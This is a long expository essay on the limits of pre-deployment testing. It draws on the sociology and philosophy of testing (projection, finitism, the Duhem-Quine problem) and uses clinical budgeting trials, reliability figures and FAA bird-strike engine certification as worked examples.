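# How far testing before deployment can establish what an engineered system will do in new conditions

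## What a test is asked to show

Testing before deployment means trying out an engineered system under chosen conditions to learn how it will behave once people depend on it. Aircraft makers run new engines on a stand, armed forces fire missiles at targets in the Pacific, and AI companies put a new model through thousands of set tasks. Regulators and customers then treat the results as evidence about future events. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the test resembled actual use, and people who agree on every test reading can still disagree about how close the resemblance was.

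*Testing in the Wild* (Rooksby, Rouncefield and Sommerville) cites a UK parliamentary committee's finding that inadequate testing played a central role in the problems at the opening of Heathrow's Terminal 5, when 23,205 bags were temporarily lost and 54 flights were cancelled, at an estimated cost to British Airways of £25 million. A harder case is a system that passes competent tests and still fails, because conditions in use differed from the test in a way the testers had thought unimportant.

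### Tests and their conditions

The word "test" applies to many activities. In *Put to the Test*, the sociologists Marres and Stark (2020) mention stress tests for banks and nuclear plants, citizenship tests, screen tests and sound tests. The preprint's abstract defines a test as "an orchestrated attempt to reveal an entity's potentially unknown properties or capacities". Software engineers have a narrower definition. Rooksby and colleagues, drawing on a textbook by Jorgensen, define a test as exercising software with test cases, either to find failures or to demonstrate correct execution. These two goals can call for different tests, because someone looking for failures will choose harsh and unusual inputs, while someone demonstrating correct execution may stay close to what the designers expected.

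Test conditions are the inputs, surroundings, equipment and operators in a test. Real conditions are the corresponding circumstances in use. The choice of test conditions can rest on ordinary considerations, as it did at a small software company that Rooksby and colleagues studied. The company had written a "push server", a program that sends one message to many mobile devices at once. The programmers guessed that their customer had about 1,000 users, and they hoped for bigger customers soon. They tested the server with 5,000 connections, partly because five people were available and each could simulate 1,000 connections on one machine. When all the messages came through, they doubled the number of connections.

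A result like this raises three questions. The first is whether the system passed. It did at 5,000 connections, and nobody in the room doubted it. The second is whether the test measures what it claims to measure. One programmer worried that his machine might fail with 10,000 sockets (open network connections), but such a failure might have shown the limits of that machine and little about the server software. The third is whether the result will hold elsewhere. The test used simulated connections from five machines in one office to represent a thousand real devices carried by mobile workers, so the server's success is evidence that it will work for them only if the differences between the two settings would not make it fail.

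*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on the evaluation of AI systems, separates the second and third questions, which are easily confused. In its terms, a projection extends an interpretation, prediction or explanation from specified observations to unobserved cases, and not every problem of validity is a problem of projection. For instance, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) may have a wrong answer key, which would make the score inaccurate even for the tasks it contains. Such a defect can block a projection, but fixing it is not enough to support one. According to the paper, support must also be judged for each particular inference, never for a benchmark in general. The same score may be good evidence about further questions from the same template but poor evidence about open-ended professional work.

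### Projection in three directions

Trevor Pinch had earlier used the term "projection" in the sociology of technology, in a 1993 article that, as Marres and Stark recount, treated tests as the technological counterpart of scientific experiments. For Pinch, every test involves a projection from how the technology behaves in the test to how it behaves in use. The projection rests on a similarity judgement that test and real conditions are alike in every respect that matters to the result.

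*The User Paradox in Technology Testing* (Hetland, 2011) summarises Pinch's view of testing as an attempt to specify how a technology will perform, is performing or has performed. Pinch calls these prospective, current and retrospective testing.

| Kind of testing | What testers observe | What they infer | The similarity judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use (prospective) | Behaviour under conditions that the testers arranged | How the system will behave in service | Service will resemble the test in every respect that affects the result |
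| In use (current) | Readings and spot checks from a working system | How the system is performing now, including where nobody is checking | The checked occasions resemble the unchecked ones |
| After a failure (retrospective) | Behaviour of surviving parts, replicas or models | What the system did when it failed | The reconstruction resembles the conditions of the failure |

Even retrospective testing requires inference, because investigators know how the event ended but cannot run it again. When they tested material from the O-rings, the rubber seals in the boosters of the space shuttle Challenger, they had to infer from laboratory results how the seals had behaved during the launch.

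Projection is a different difficulty from the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. No number of past observations logically guarantees the next one. A bolt that has held under ten thousand loads may break under the next, and the reply that nature has so far behaved regularly only adds another past observation to the pile. The problem bears on every inference from experience with equal force, and so it gives nobody a reason to prefer one test to another. It would remain even if a test copied real conditions perfectly. Projection is a matter of the differences between test and use, which vary from one test to the next and which better testing can sometimes reduce. (Finitism, the view that past cases never fix how a category applies to the next case, raises a further doubt, about what it means to call two sets of conditions the same.)

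### A budgeting system on trial

One of Pinch's own cases was clinical budgeting, a way of allocating hospital money that gives doctors their own budget and more responsibility for planning how to spend it. Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay (1992), in *Shaping Technology/Building Society*, edited by Wiebe Bijker and John Law, call it a "social technology" because its purpose is to change what people do, though it may include computers and software. They studied a project that Iden Wickings, a former administrator in the UK's National Health Service (NHS), began in 1979 with government money. His team tried the system in three NHS districts, Oldham, Southend and East Birmingham. Doctors and managers in each district were to agree in advance on spending for different aspects of care.

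As a prospective test, the project was meant to support an inference from three districts to the whole service. That inference depended on the judgement that doctors and managers elsewhere would work under much the same pressures as those in the trial. The team abandoned East Birmingham early because managers there did not cooperate, and progress in the other two districts fell well short of expectations.

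The same project illustrates current testing, since the team took readings while the system ran in working hospitals. The team tracked spending on drugs, X-rays and consumables, compared overall use of resources with that of control districts, and looked at how doctors managed their patients. It hoped to infer from these figures whether doctors were changing their practice. That inference is sound only if the control districts were like the trial districts in every relevant respect except the budgets, and the measured activities were typical of those not measured. The figures gave no firm evidence of any change.

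Wickings and his colleagues then reasoned back from the poor results to their causes, as happens in retrospective testing. They pointed to the reorganisation of the NHS during the five years of the research, along with staff changes and some industrial action. By their account, conditions had been unusually difficult, so the results were little guide to how the system would perform in normal times. Nobody reran the trial under calmer conditions to check. The independent group that evaluated the project nevertheless concluded that the system had "in principle" the right ingredients, and recommended extending it across the NHS.

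Wickings's team accepted that the trial had gone badly but denied that normal use would resemble it. Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay noticed that this reverses a familiar argument about missile testing, in which critics discounted successful tests on the grounds that a real war would be different. In principle, somebody can always appeal to different conditions, either to discount a success or to excuse a failure.

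The excuse that a trial took place in abnormal conditions is always available, but it is stronger in some cases than in others. The health economist Tony Culyer, introducing an article by Wickings and a colleague in 1985, referred to "three recent major organisational changes" in the NHS. If upheaval came that often, an unsettled district was a fair sample of the conditions the system would meet, and the excuse is weak. If the excuse was sound, the trial could not count in the system's favour either, so the case for spreading the system had to rest on something else. A member of the evaluation group later told the sociologists that the group had drifted into helping the experiments to work. If that help affected the results, it was another feature of the trial that hospitals adopting the system later might not have.

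A more charitable reading of the project is possible, and Pinch, Ashmore and Mulkay gave it more space than they had in an earlier draft. In an interview, Wickings was uneasy with the word "experiment" and preferred to speak of learning under what conditions such a system was likely to succeed. On that view, the reorganisation was part of what there was to learn about, so it makes little sense to subtract its effects from the result. It was also an achievement that the ward sisters in Southend enjoyed holding budgets, because a system that its users reject will fail whatever its other merits. This reading supports the project as research more than it supports the recommendation to spread the system, which still needed an inference from districts where people had learned something to districts where nobody had tried it.

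### Testing the user

The budgeting trial depended on assumptions about the people who would use the system. Peter West, a health economist critical of the idea, described the central assumption that if hospitals charge services to a doctor's own budget, expensive treatment uses up the budget faster, and the doctor must choose between treating fewer patients and spending less on each. Economists describe shoppers in the same way. If a doctor ignored the budget or could not get the figures from the managers, the system would fail even if the software worked correctly.

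Pinch argued more generally that manufacturers cannot be sure users will be able to do what a product requires, so a trial of the product also tests the manufacturer's assumptions about the user. Hetland quotes him as saying that the issue is "the projection from test to actual use of the user". The similarity judgement must therefore cover people as well as surroundings. It has to consider whether the volunteers in a trial have the same skills, patience and motives as later users, and whether the volunteers would behave the same way without an experimenter present.

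A trial can produce some of the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Hetland, who followed trials of communication technology for close to thirty years, reports that users tend to prefer whichever medium the experimenters suggest would be most effective. He connects this with the "experimenter expectancy effect", the tendency of results to favour what the experimenter expected even when the experimenter tries to avoid bias. Users who get no such suggestion from experimenters may behave differently, and a favourable result would then overstate what the product can do for them.

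### Reliability as a measured property

Much testing aims to estimate reliability, the probability that a system will do what is required of it for a stated time under stated conditions. In *The Aviation Paradox*, a study of how regulators assess airliners and nuclear reactors, Downer (2017) argues that reliability is odd to measure because it is a "negative" property, the absence of failure, whereas mass, density and volume are properties that an object displays. A single weighing gives a usable figure for mass, but a machine that runs for an hour without failing might fail every few hours or once a century.

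Reliability also depends on circumstances. Downer gives the example of infantry rifles. Armies usually estimate a rifle's reliability from how often it failed in past service, assuming that its use and manufacture stay the same. When American infantry began fighting in Vietnam, a humid climate and changed norms of discipline undermined much of the existing data, even though the rifles were the same model as before.

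An operational profile describes the conditions that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. The system's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates in those conditions, weighted by the share of use in each. For example, suppose a hypothetical rifle jams once in 1,000 shots in dry air and once in 100 in humid air. If nine-tenths of the test shots are in dry air, the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0019, or about one jam in 530 shots. In a campaign where nine-tenths of the shots are in humid air, the rate is 0.0091, or about one in 110. The same rifle jams almost five times as often in the campaign, even though every test measurement was correct, because the mixture of conditions is different. The test results can be reweighted to match the campaign only because the test included some shots in humid air.

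People must also judge what counts as a failure. Airliners carry more engines than they need for flight, so they can still land safely if one stops. When that happens, a maintenance department will record a failed engine, while someone counting crashes will record a flight without failure. Both records are accurate, but they give very different figures for the same flight. In Downer's account, reliability is therefore "interpretive" as well as contextual, and a figure means little until its users know which events were counted.

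A reliability figure for a rifle can be based on experience. Airliners and reactors need a figure before they enter service, often as a condition of being built, when there are no service records to extrapolate from. The operational profile behind the figure, meaning the conditions of use it assumes, is then a forecast.

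## The finitist argument about similarity

A forecast of the conditions of use helps a tester only if someone can compare those conditions with the test conditions. Finitists hold that no such comparison is final. Their argument began as a theory of how words apply to things.

Suppose a company plans to sell a garden lamp that should keep working in the rain. An engineer sprays twenty of the lamps with tap water from a nozzle for an hour, then opens them and finds all twenty dry inside. She concludes that the lamps will survive rain in customers' gardens. Her similarity judgement is that an hour under the nozzle is like rain in every respect that affects whether water gets in.

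### Rules, emeralds and baggage

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil writes the right numbers up to 1000 and then continues with 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. The teacher cannot refute him by pointing to the earlier numbers, because they also fit the rule "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

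Saul Kripke sharpened the puzzle in 1982. Someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier sums fit both functions. Kripke argued that no fact about her past calculations, or about what went through her mind, settles which function she meant. Similarly, the lamp engineer's twenty results fit both "stays dry under falling water" and "stays dry under this nozzle and leaks everywhere else".

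Nelson Goodman had found the same difficulty in predictions about nature. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is examined before a chosen date and found to be green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Before that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue, yet "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" give different predictions about the first emerald examined after it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, the lesson is that learning by induction requires distinguishing projectible predicates, such as "green", whose past instances support predictions about new cases, from non-projectible ones. Quine (1969) found the intuitive explanation in similarity, since two green emeralds are more alike than two grue ones of which only one is green. He also thought that nothing is more basic to thought and language than similarity,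 but that the general notion of it had a dubious scientific standing.

Real products can have properties like grue. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and applied the full emissions controls only while the test ran. The test results were equally consistent with the cars being clean all the time and with their being clean only during tests.

In "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970), Goodman criticised the notion of similarity itself. Any two things are alike in some respect, so calling them similar conveys little until someone specifies the respect. In his example of baggage at an airport, a spectator may notice shape and colour, while the pilot cares about weight and the passenger about destination and ownership. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them, and when. Likewise, a photographer might find the engineer's spray a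 good match for rain, while the designer of the lamp's seal, who thinks about water pressure at the joint, might find it a poor one.

### The Edinburgh argument, step by step

The philosopher Mary Hesse pictured scientific knowledge as a network of concepts. *The impossibility of finitism* (Tyfield, 2008) cites a summary in which generalisations of varying certainty link the concepts to one another and accumulated instances link them to the world. Barry Barnes and David Bloor, sociologists at Edinburgh, drew on Hesse and Wittgenstein to explain how communities extend such a network to new cases.

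Barnes gives the clearest illustration in *Concept Application as Social Activity*. He imagines an English-speaking society whose members learned the word "child" by having children pointed out to them, and "fetus" from animal embryos. They have not yet discussed what grows in the human womb. When they begin to, some call it an unborn child and others a fetus. Each side can claim to follow the strongest resemblance, and swapping the two words turns one side's argument into the other's. Barnes concludes that earlier usage does not decide between them, but that their interests may. He intended this as a model of all classification, including routine cases such as recognizing another cat.

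Applied to testing, the argument has six steps:

1. People learn the words that describe tests and use, such as "rain" and "leak", from a finite number of examples.
2. Every new case resembles those examples in some respects and differs from them in others.
3. No scale adds up the resemblances and differences independently of somebody's purpose.
4. Definitions do not remove the difficulty, because people must also apply the words in the definition.
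5. Past use therefore never fixes whether a new case belongs under a word. People decide, and they can later decide differently.
6. To say that real conditions are like test conditions in every respect that matters is to apply words to a new case, so nobody can settle it for good.

Learning from examples is a plausible account of "rain" but a less obvious one of "millimetre", for which engineers have written standards and instruments. Barnes answers that a definition only moves the open-endedness to other words, and he is right. If the lamp company defines rain as drops falling at up to 10 millimetres an hour, someone must still decide whether sleet counts as drops, and whether a gauge in a sheltered corner measures what falls on the lamp. He also claims that nobody can mitigate the consequences of this open-endedness or restrict their scope, which is much less convincing. Two engineers who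 disagree about whether last night's rain was "heavy" will usually agree on the reading of a gauge, so a definition based on that reading mitigates the consequences by making disagreements rarer.

The claim that every new case differs from the old ones matters even when a factory makes thousands of lamps to one design. Barnes shows why with an example about colours. Between any two colours, one can place a series of shades so fine that nobody sees a difference between neighbours. A person who calls each shade the same colour as the last will go from one end to the other without noticing. A manufacturer can make changes that are just as gradual, with a slightly cheaper seal one year and a slightly thinner case the next. Each change is too small to justify a new test, and eventually the factory is selling a lamp that nobody has sprayed.

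The claim that no neutral scale of resemblance exists is the most disputed step, because psychologists have built such scales. *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) uses two of them to answer Goodman. Peter Gärdenfors treats similarity as closeness in a geometrical space of qualities, and Amos Tversky compares sets of features. The paper's conclusion is that Goodman's critique contained valuable insights but does not justify dismissing similarity. Tversky's formula for two things A and B is

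similarity = θ × f(features they share) − α × f(features of A alone) − β × f(features of B alone)

where f adds up the weights of the features, and θ, α and β set how much shared and distinctive features count. For simplicity, let all three equal 1. Suppose that rain and the spray share falling water (weight 3) and a low temperature (weight 1), that only rain comes with gusts of wind (weight 1), and that only the spray contains chlorine (weight 1). The score is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If gusts have a weight of 5, the score drops to −2. The formula is exact, but somebody has to supply the weights.

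The engineer wants to know only whether water gets in, so she can weight each feature by its effect on the seal. She does not need a general measure of how closely her spray resembles rain. If gusts force water past the seal, they deserve a high weight whatever anyone's interests are. The lack of a neutral scale is therefore a minor problem for a similarity judgement about a stated result. She still has to find out which features affect the seal, but that is a factual question.

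Barnes also considers the objection that most classification involves no decision, since people just see a cat and think "cat". He accepts this as a description but denies that automatic agreement makes a judgement correct, because communities sometimes overrule it. They discount what everyone sees, for example, when they call it an optical illusion. Doctors routinely tell the living from the dead, but they could one day conclude that their method had been wrong. Testers could likewise agree on a standard spray test for years and then reject it. These examples are enough to show that no similarity judgement is beyond revision.

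Barnes also concludes that statements containing such words are not determinately true or false, because nobody has yet fixed how the words will apply in future. On that view, "this lamp withstands rain" is neither determinately true nor determinately false until someone decides whether sleet counts as rain. A sceptic about testing does not need this claim, and an engineer can largely avoid the problem by saying "rain, not counting sleet", which lets her be plainly right or wrong about an ordinary shower.

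### Five claims about classification

Barnes, Bloor and John Henry stated the theory most fully in *Scientific Knowledge* (1996). Tyfield lists five claims that define finitism in the book, and each has a counterpart in the lamp test.

| Claim about classification | Counterpart in the lamp test |
|---|---|
| Future applications of terms are open-ended | Twenty dry lamps do not settle whether sleet, or a garden sprinkler, is "rain" of the kind the engineer tested |
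| No act of classification is ever indefeasibly correct | However good her reasons for treating the spray as a stand-in for rain, further evidence could defeat them |
| All acts of classification are revisable | If gusts turn out to matter, the company can decide that the old result was never a test of rain |
| Successive applications of a term are not independent | Once the company accepts the spray test for one lamp, it has a precedent for the next model |
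| Applications of different terms are not independent | If sleet counts as rain, the company must also rethink "ordinary use", "misuse" and "defect" |

Suppose a customer returns a lamp that leaked in sleet. The company would prefer that sleet not count as rain under the warranty, and the customer would prefer that it did. In Barnes's view, such interests need not distort anything, because people use them to choose between rationally defensible options. That fits the warranty dispute, since the weather doesn't determine what a guarantee should cover. But it fits poorly when the question is whether sleet gets past the seal, because the company can find that out and its preference doesn't affect the answer.

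### Endless factors and finite controls

John Downer uses the word "finitism" for a different argument. The quality of any test, according to Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, depends on the testers' ability to identify and control the variables that matter. Someone measuring the strength of a metal tries to exclude every influence except the load. Someone testing for safety tries to include every influence that users will meet, apart from the real danger to people. (Regulators who fire birds into jet engines are in this position.) Both need to know which influences matter, and philosophers call the difficulty of knowing this the problem of relevance. The argument from it is shorter than the Edinburgh one:

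1. A test is a sound guide to use only if the testers have identified and controlled every factor that affects the result.
2. The factors that might affect it are potentially endless.
3. Testers can control only finitely many.
4. Any test might therefore be unrepresentative in a way that nobody has considered.

The two arguments are also called finitist for different reasons. According to Tyfield, the name refers to the finite set of cases to which people have already applied a word, while for Downer it refers to the finite set of factors that a tester can control.

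Downer's main example is a common bacterium that a German company genetically modified in the late 1990s to turn farm waste into alcohol and a sludge that farmers could use as fertiliser. Researchers in Oregon mixed sludge containing the live bacteria into soil where wheat was growing, and the plants died within two weeks. In 2001 the lead researcher, Elaine Ingham, told a royal commission in New Zealand that the US Environmental Protection Agency had missed the danger because its initial tests used sterile soil, which lacks the organisms that the bacterium affected. Other scientists attacked her testimony. She withdrew a claim that the agency had formally approved field trials, and she conceded that her fears of a worldwide disaster went beyond what she had observed. Downer thinks her point about sterile soil still holds, because a test without soil organisms could not have shown harm that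 occurred through them.

The example supports the claim that a competent test can omit something decisive. It gives less support to the claim that the list of factors that might matter is endless, because soil organisms were an obvious candidate to the people in Oregon, who found the effect with another test. Logically, the phase of the moon or the colour of the lamp's box could also affect the seal, but nobody has reason to think they do, so an endless list of such possibilities is a weak reason to doubt a particular test. Factors that have a real effect but that nobody yet has reason to suspect are a greater concern, and only experience can show how common they are.

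Downer adds that this reasoning is circular, because testers rely on theories to decide which factors matter, and those theories rest on earlier tests that depended on assumptions of their own. The engineer ignores the chlorine in her tap water because she believes that it does not affect rubber within an hour, and somebody once tested that belief under conditions they took to be relevant. No test in this chain is free of assumptions, but the tests can differ widely from one another, and an error in one need not recur in the rest.

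The premise about identifying and controlling every factor is too strong, because a test can include a factor that nobody has identified. If the engineer leaves twenty lamps in twenty gardens over a winter, they will be exposed to gusts, frost and slugs, even if she hadn't considered slugs. She has less control than she did in the nozzle test, but the test includes more of the conditions of real use. A leak will be harder to explain, and she still has to judge that those gardens and that winter were typical.

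Different sceptical conclusions about testing depend on different parts of this reasoning. Downer's argument is enough to show that a careful test can miss the cause of a later failure. It requires no theory of meaning, because even if "leak" had a fixed definition, everyone might still be unaware that salt air rots the seal. The Edinburgh argument supports the claim that people can reopen the question of what a test was a test of, and that their interests may properly influence the answer. That would remain true even if the engineer knew every cause of every leak, since she would still have to decide whether a lamp with one harmless drop inside had passed. Either argument shows that a similarity judgement is never final, because a discovery (on Downer's account) or a decision (on the Edinburgh account) may overturn it.

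Neither argument yields a number. Downer (2024) argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessments can contain undetectable errors, and that near-perfect reliability should therefore be unattainable. That conclusion depends on both the chance of an overlooked factor and how reliable the technology must be. A lamp company has little reason to worry about a flaw that floods one lamp in a million, but an airline could not accept one that destroyed one flight in a million.

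### Blaming the test

A surprising result shows how much a test depends on assumptions about the test itself. Suppose the engineer sprays another lamp and finds water inside. Her prediction that it would stay dry rested on the hypothesis that the design is watertight (H) and on several auxiliary assumptions: that the nozzle was at the right pressure (A₁), that the technician had closed the battery cover (A₂), and that any water inside came from the spray and was not condensation (A₃). Logically, the position is this:

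If H, A₁, A₂ and A₃ are all true, then the lamp is dry. The lamp is wet, so at least one of them is false.

Logic alone does not show which assumption is false. This is the Duhem-Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine, and Downer treats it as another way of stating the problem of relevance. The company can therefore defend its design by blaming the test, as Wickings's team did after its budgeting trial, and a rival can dismiss a success by blaming the test too.

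In practice, blaming one of the test's assumptions can be hard to defend, because each assumption has consequences that people can check. The engineer can put a gauge on the nozzle, or spray a lamp she knows is sound. If the gauge reads normally and the sound lamp stays dry inside, anyone who still blames the nozzle must suppose that it malfunctioned only during the original test. That is possible, but a faulty lamp is a better explanation.

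Harry Collins described a tighter circle in *Changing Order* (1985), his study of how scientists repeat one another's experiments. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, faint ripples in space. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing convincing. To know whether their detectors worked, they had to know whether a working detector would register waves. That depended on whether detectable waves were reaching the Earth, which was what they had built the detectors to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenter's regress and argued that physicists relied on more than experiment to get out of it.

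Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replied that calibration breaks the circle. Physicists fed artificial pulses of known size into their detectors and checked that the detectors registered them. Collins had already pointed out that calibration assumes the artificial pulse is enough like a gravitational wave, which is itself a similarity judgement. Franklin could answer that this judgement is easier to support than the original claim, which will often be true.

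A test rig can lead to the same regress. The engineer's nozzle is a good test if it separates the lamps that will survive rain from those that will not, but she wanted the nozzle to learn which ones would. She can escape the regress by leaving some lamps outdoors and opening them in the spring. Escape is much harder when the real conditions are too rare, dangerous or far in the future to observe.

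### Defeasible, arbitrary and unjustified

All of these arguments support the conclusion that similarity judgements are defeasible, meaning that they can be reasonable on present evidence and still give way to later evidence. It does not follow that they are arbitrary or unjustified. A judgement is arbitrary if nothing favours it over its alternatives, and unjustified if the person making it lacks good enough reasons for it, even if some reasons exist.

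Suppose the engineer has sprayed lamps at several pressures and from several angles, and has left others outdoors through a wet winter. Her judgement that the lamp will survive ordinary rain is defeasible, since a new cleaning fluid might rot the seal next year, but it is justified and not arbitrary. Her choice to run the spray for sixty minutes rather than sixty-one was arbitrary but harmless. A colleague who infers that the lamp will survive rain because it survived a fall onto concrete has an unjustified belief, even if the lamp never leaks. The engineer and her colleague could revise any of these judgements, so being revisable does not show how good a judgement is.

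Downer's own theory depends on distinguishing defeasible beliefs from unjustified ones. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) defines epistemic accidents as failures that result from engineering beliefs that were logical and well founded but turned out to be false. If every defeasible belief were unjustified, no belief would ever have been well founded, and nobody could distinguish an epistemic accident from one caused by carelessness.

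### Whether finitism proves too much

Some philosophers think the Edinburgh version implies more than defeasibility. Tyfield grants that no wording of a rule excludes every deviant interpretation, but he denies that a rule can therefore mean anything at all. He thinks the mistake comes from treating a class as only "its accepted instances at a given point of time", in the words of Barnes, Bloor and Henry. On that view, the list of past members either logically dictates the next member or provides no guidance. Tyfield thinks this is a false choice, because a meaning can constrain the next application without fully determining it.

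He supports this with an example in which the teacher says "trung tring" instead of telling the pupil to add, and the pupil responds by standing on a chair. The response is not striking, because the words had no meaning for it to depart from. The strange number series is striking only because we already understand the rule. If past uses of "rain" put no limit at all on future ones, a hairdryer would be as good a rain test as a nozzle, and the word would be as meaningless as "trung tring".

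Tyfield uses the same point against the appeal to interests. Finitists say that people's interests help to settle cases that rules do not. But pursuing an interest also means applying a general aim to a new case. If general terms never guide anyone, then "avoid costly warranty claims" cannot guide the lamp company, and its interests cannot explain what it does. Critics of testing have reason to take this seriously, because if all similarity judgements were equally good, nobody could fault the agency for choosing sterile soil. Downer's complaint about that choice assumes that live soil was more like a farmer's field.

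Finitists reply that they never said every use of a word is as good as any other. Barnes regards widespread agreement in unreflective use as a condition of communication, and even of society, but he denies that past meanings produce this agreement by logic. Bloor (2016), in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution*, attributes it to teaching and correction. A teacher points to a few pendulums, and the pupil then tries out the word on new objects. The pupil's private sense of similarity alone is not a standard, since whatever seemed right to the pupil would count as right. Corrections from the teacher, and later from other speakers, supply a shared standard of reasonable similarity. Bloor insists that the pendulum is still no less a material object on this account.

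On this account precedents do constrain people, through training and correction. Others would soon correct a speaker who called the hairdryer a rain test. The reply therefore answers the charge that finitism permits any classification. It explains error less well, because a whole trade can agree that its rain test is adequate while its lamps fill with water. Barnes allows that a community may come to think it was wrong, but he treats that as another of the community's decisions. In the lamp case, the community is under pressure to decide because there is water in the lamps. Someone must classify the water as a leak rather than condensation, but it is there however they classify it. On both Tyfield's view and a moderate finitism, past cases guide the next one without determining it, and a tester needs no more than that from either.

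The physicist David Mermin raised a more practical objection in a 1998 exchange with Bloor, which Tyfield recounts. Mermin wrote that physicists rarely have too many plausible theories and usually struggle to find even one. Bloor answered that nothing ever works properly, so we have to explain why people prefer one imperfect theory to another. Tyfield thinks this reply distorts Mermin's point. Engineers investigating a leak will probably side with Mermin, since it can take weeks to find a single explanation that fits all the measurements. Bloor's question is harder to dismiss when they design a test. Bloor borrows an example from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in which a textbook table lists a predicted value of 1.732 beside a measured value of 1.725. Students learn from the table that a gap of this size counts as agreement, and Kuhn could find no outside criterion for how close is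 close enough. Tests don't match use exactly either, so someone has to choose which mismatches to accept.

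## Choosing test conditions before use: jet engines and missiles

Engine makers face that choice each time they seek certification for a jet engine's ability to withstand bird strikes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) will not approve a new airliner engine until its maker has shown what happens when birds enter it, usually by firing dead birds from a compressed-air cannon into the running engine. The rules set the weight, number and speed of the birds, and each figure depends on a judgement about which features of a real collision matter.

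Most airliners have turbofan engines, in which a large fan at the front drives most of the air around the engine's core. The rest enters the core, where compressor blades squeeze it before fuel burns in it. If a bird strikes the outer part of the fan, it may bend some blades, but the engine will typically keep running at lower thrust. A bird that goes in near the hub can reach the core, and damage there may leave the engine with almost no useful thrust.

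### Finding the worst collision

The FAA's *Bird Ingestion Certification Standards* (2023) recommends that engine manufacturers first identify the "critical impact parameter", meaning the stress, bending or twisting that will do the engine most harm. For most modern turbofans, this is the stress on the leading edge of a fan blade. Manufacturers then use calculations and tests on separate components to work out how this stress depends on the bird's mass and speed, the fan's speed, the shape of the blades and the point of impact. Finally, they choose the most damaging combination within the rule's limits and fire birds into a complete engine under those conditions.

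This procedure deals in practice with the endless list of factors in Downer's finitist argument, and it makes the similarity judgement easier to defend. If the test is at least as harsh as any collision the rule covers, it need not resemble a typical one, because an engine that survives it should survive milder collisions. But this works only if the testers have found the worst case for every part whose failure matters.

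The current rule is in the eCFR's *Bird ingestion* (the eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations). It scales the birds to the area of the engine's inlet. An engine like those on many Airbus A320s, with an inlet of about two square metres, would face these tests if its maker applied for approval today:

| Test | Birds and targets | Engine power and bird speed | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
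| Medium flocking birds | One of 2.53 lb at the core and four of 1.54 lb at the fan, within about a second | Full take-off power; the most damaging airspeed in normal flight below 1,500 feet | No lasting loss of more than 25% of thrust; the engine runs for 20 more minutes |
| Large single bird | One of 6.05 lb at the most vulnerable exposed point on the fan blades | Full take-off power; 200 knots | No dangerous debris or uncontrolled fire; the engine stays attached and can shut down |
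| Flocking bird in the core, during climb | One of 2.53 lb, aimed to send as much of it as possible into the core | The lowest fan speed expected in a climb through 3,000 feet; 261 knots | The throttle can restore at least half of take-off thrust; the engine runs for 20 more minutes |

An engine may lose all its thrust in the large-bird test and still pass, because an airliner can fly on its other engine. A flock can hit both engines at once, so an engine must keep working after it takes in medium birds. It then runs for 20 minutes, with set changes of throttle, to simulate a return to the airport and a landing. Engines with inlets of 2.5 square metres or more must also keep running after taking in a large flocking bird weighing between 4.08 and 5.51 pounds.

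The test bird weights are a compromise. For the Aerospace Industries Association's *Bird Ingestion Working Group Report* (2012), manufacturers and regulators examined about 11,300 records of birds entering engines. About 90% of the birds weighed 2.5 pounds or less. Covering 91% would require a 2.9-pound test bird, which is 16% heavier, and each further percentage point would require a larger increase. The recorded weights are approximate because a bird can't be weighed after it has gone through an engine, so it is usually assigned the average weight for its species. A Canada goose is recorded as 8 pounds, though a male of one subspecies may weigh 13.8 pounds and a similar-looking female of another 5.4.

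### What engineers dispute

*Epistemological Chicken* (Downer 2009) describes several arguments about these tests, including one over which species of bird to use, since the rule does not specify one. Testers often use chickens, although jet engines seldom strike them in service. Birds of equal mass differ in shape and density, and engineers have found that small differences can change the "slice mass", the amount of bird that one blade cuts. After a cormorant badly damaged an American Airlines engine in 2004, the airline's spokesperson said that cormorants are chunkier than a "looser, watery bird". The airline had an interest in blaming an unusual bird, but engineers could check the explanation.

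Critics also dispute the size of the flock. The small-bird test uses at most sixteen birds, and one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. (Many of those probably hit the wings or fuselage and never entered an engine, so the comparison exaggerates the gap.)

Critics also objected to the speed of the test. Testers fired the birds at about 200 knots, roughly an airliner's speed during take-off and landing, but critics wanted 250 knots, the usual limit below 10,000 feet. The FAA answered that 200 knots was more likely to produce the highest stress at the critical point on the blade. The pilots' association called this an unproven assumption. Downer thought both sides were relying on assumptions that nobody had tested or could test.

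Deciding whether a test result is valid can also require judgement. According to Downer, the FAA may call for a retest if the birds miss their designated points, or if two birds strike the same blade, because it considers a double strike unrepresentative. Two birds in a real flock could well strike the same blade, so the ruling makes more sense if the test is meant to subject every engine to the same specified impact.

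### Why a more realistic test can reveal less

In *When the Chick Hits the Fan* (2007), Downer described a trade-off between representativeness (how closely a test resembles real use) and reproducibility (how exactly the test and its result can be repeated). In 2009 he called bird-strike tests a "delicate bargain between representativeness and practicality".

Aiming the bird at an engine's core is less realistic than letting it enter at a random point, as birds do in flight, but it is a much better way to find a weak core and to compare engines. If the FAA used random entry points, an engine with a fragile core would pass a one-bird test about 90% of the time, because the core's opening is only about a tenth of the inlet area. Even ten random shots would all miss the core with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so two makers could submit identical engines and get opposite results.

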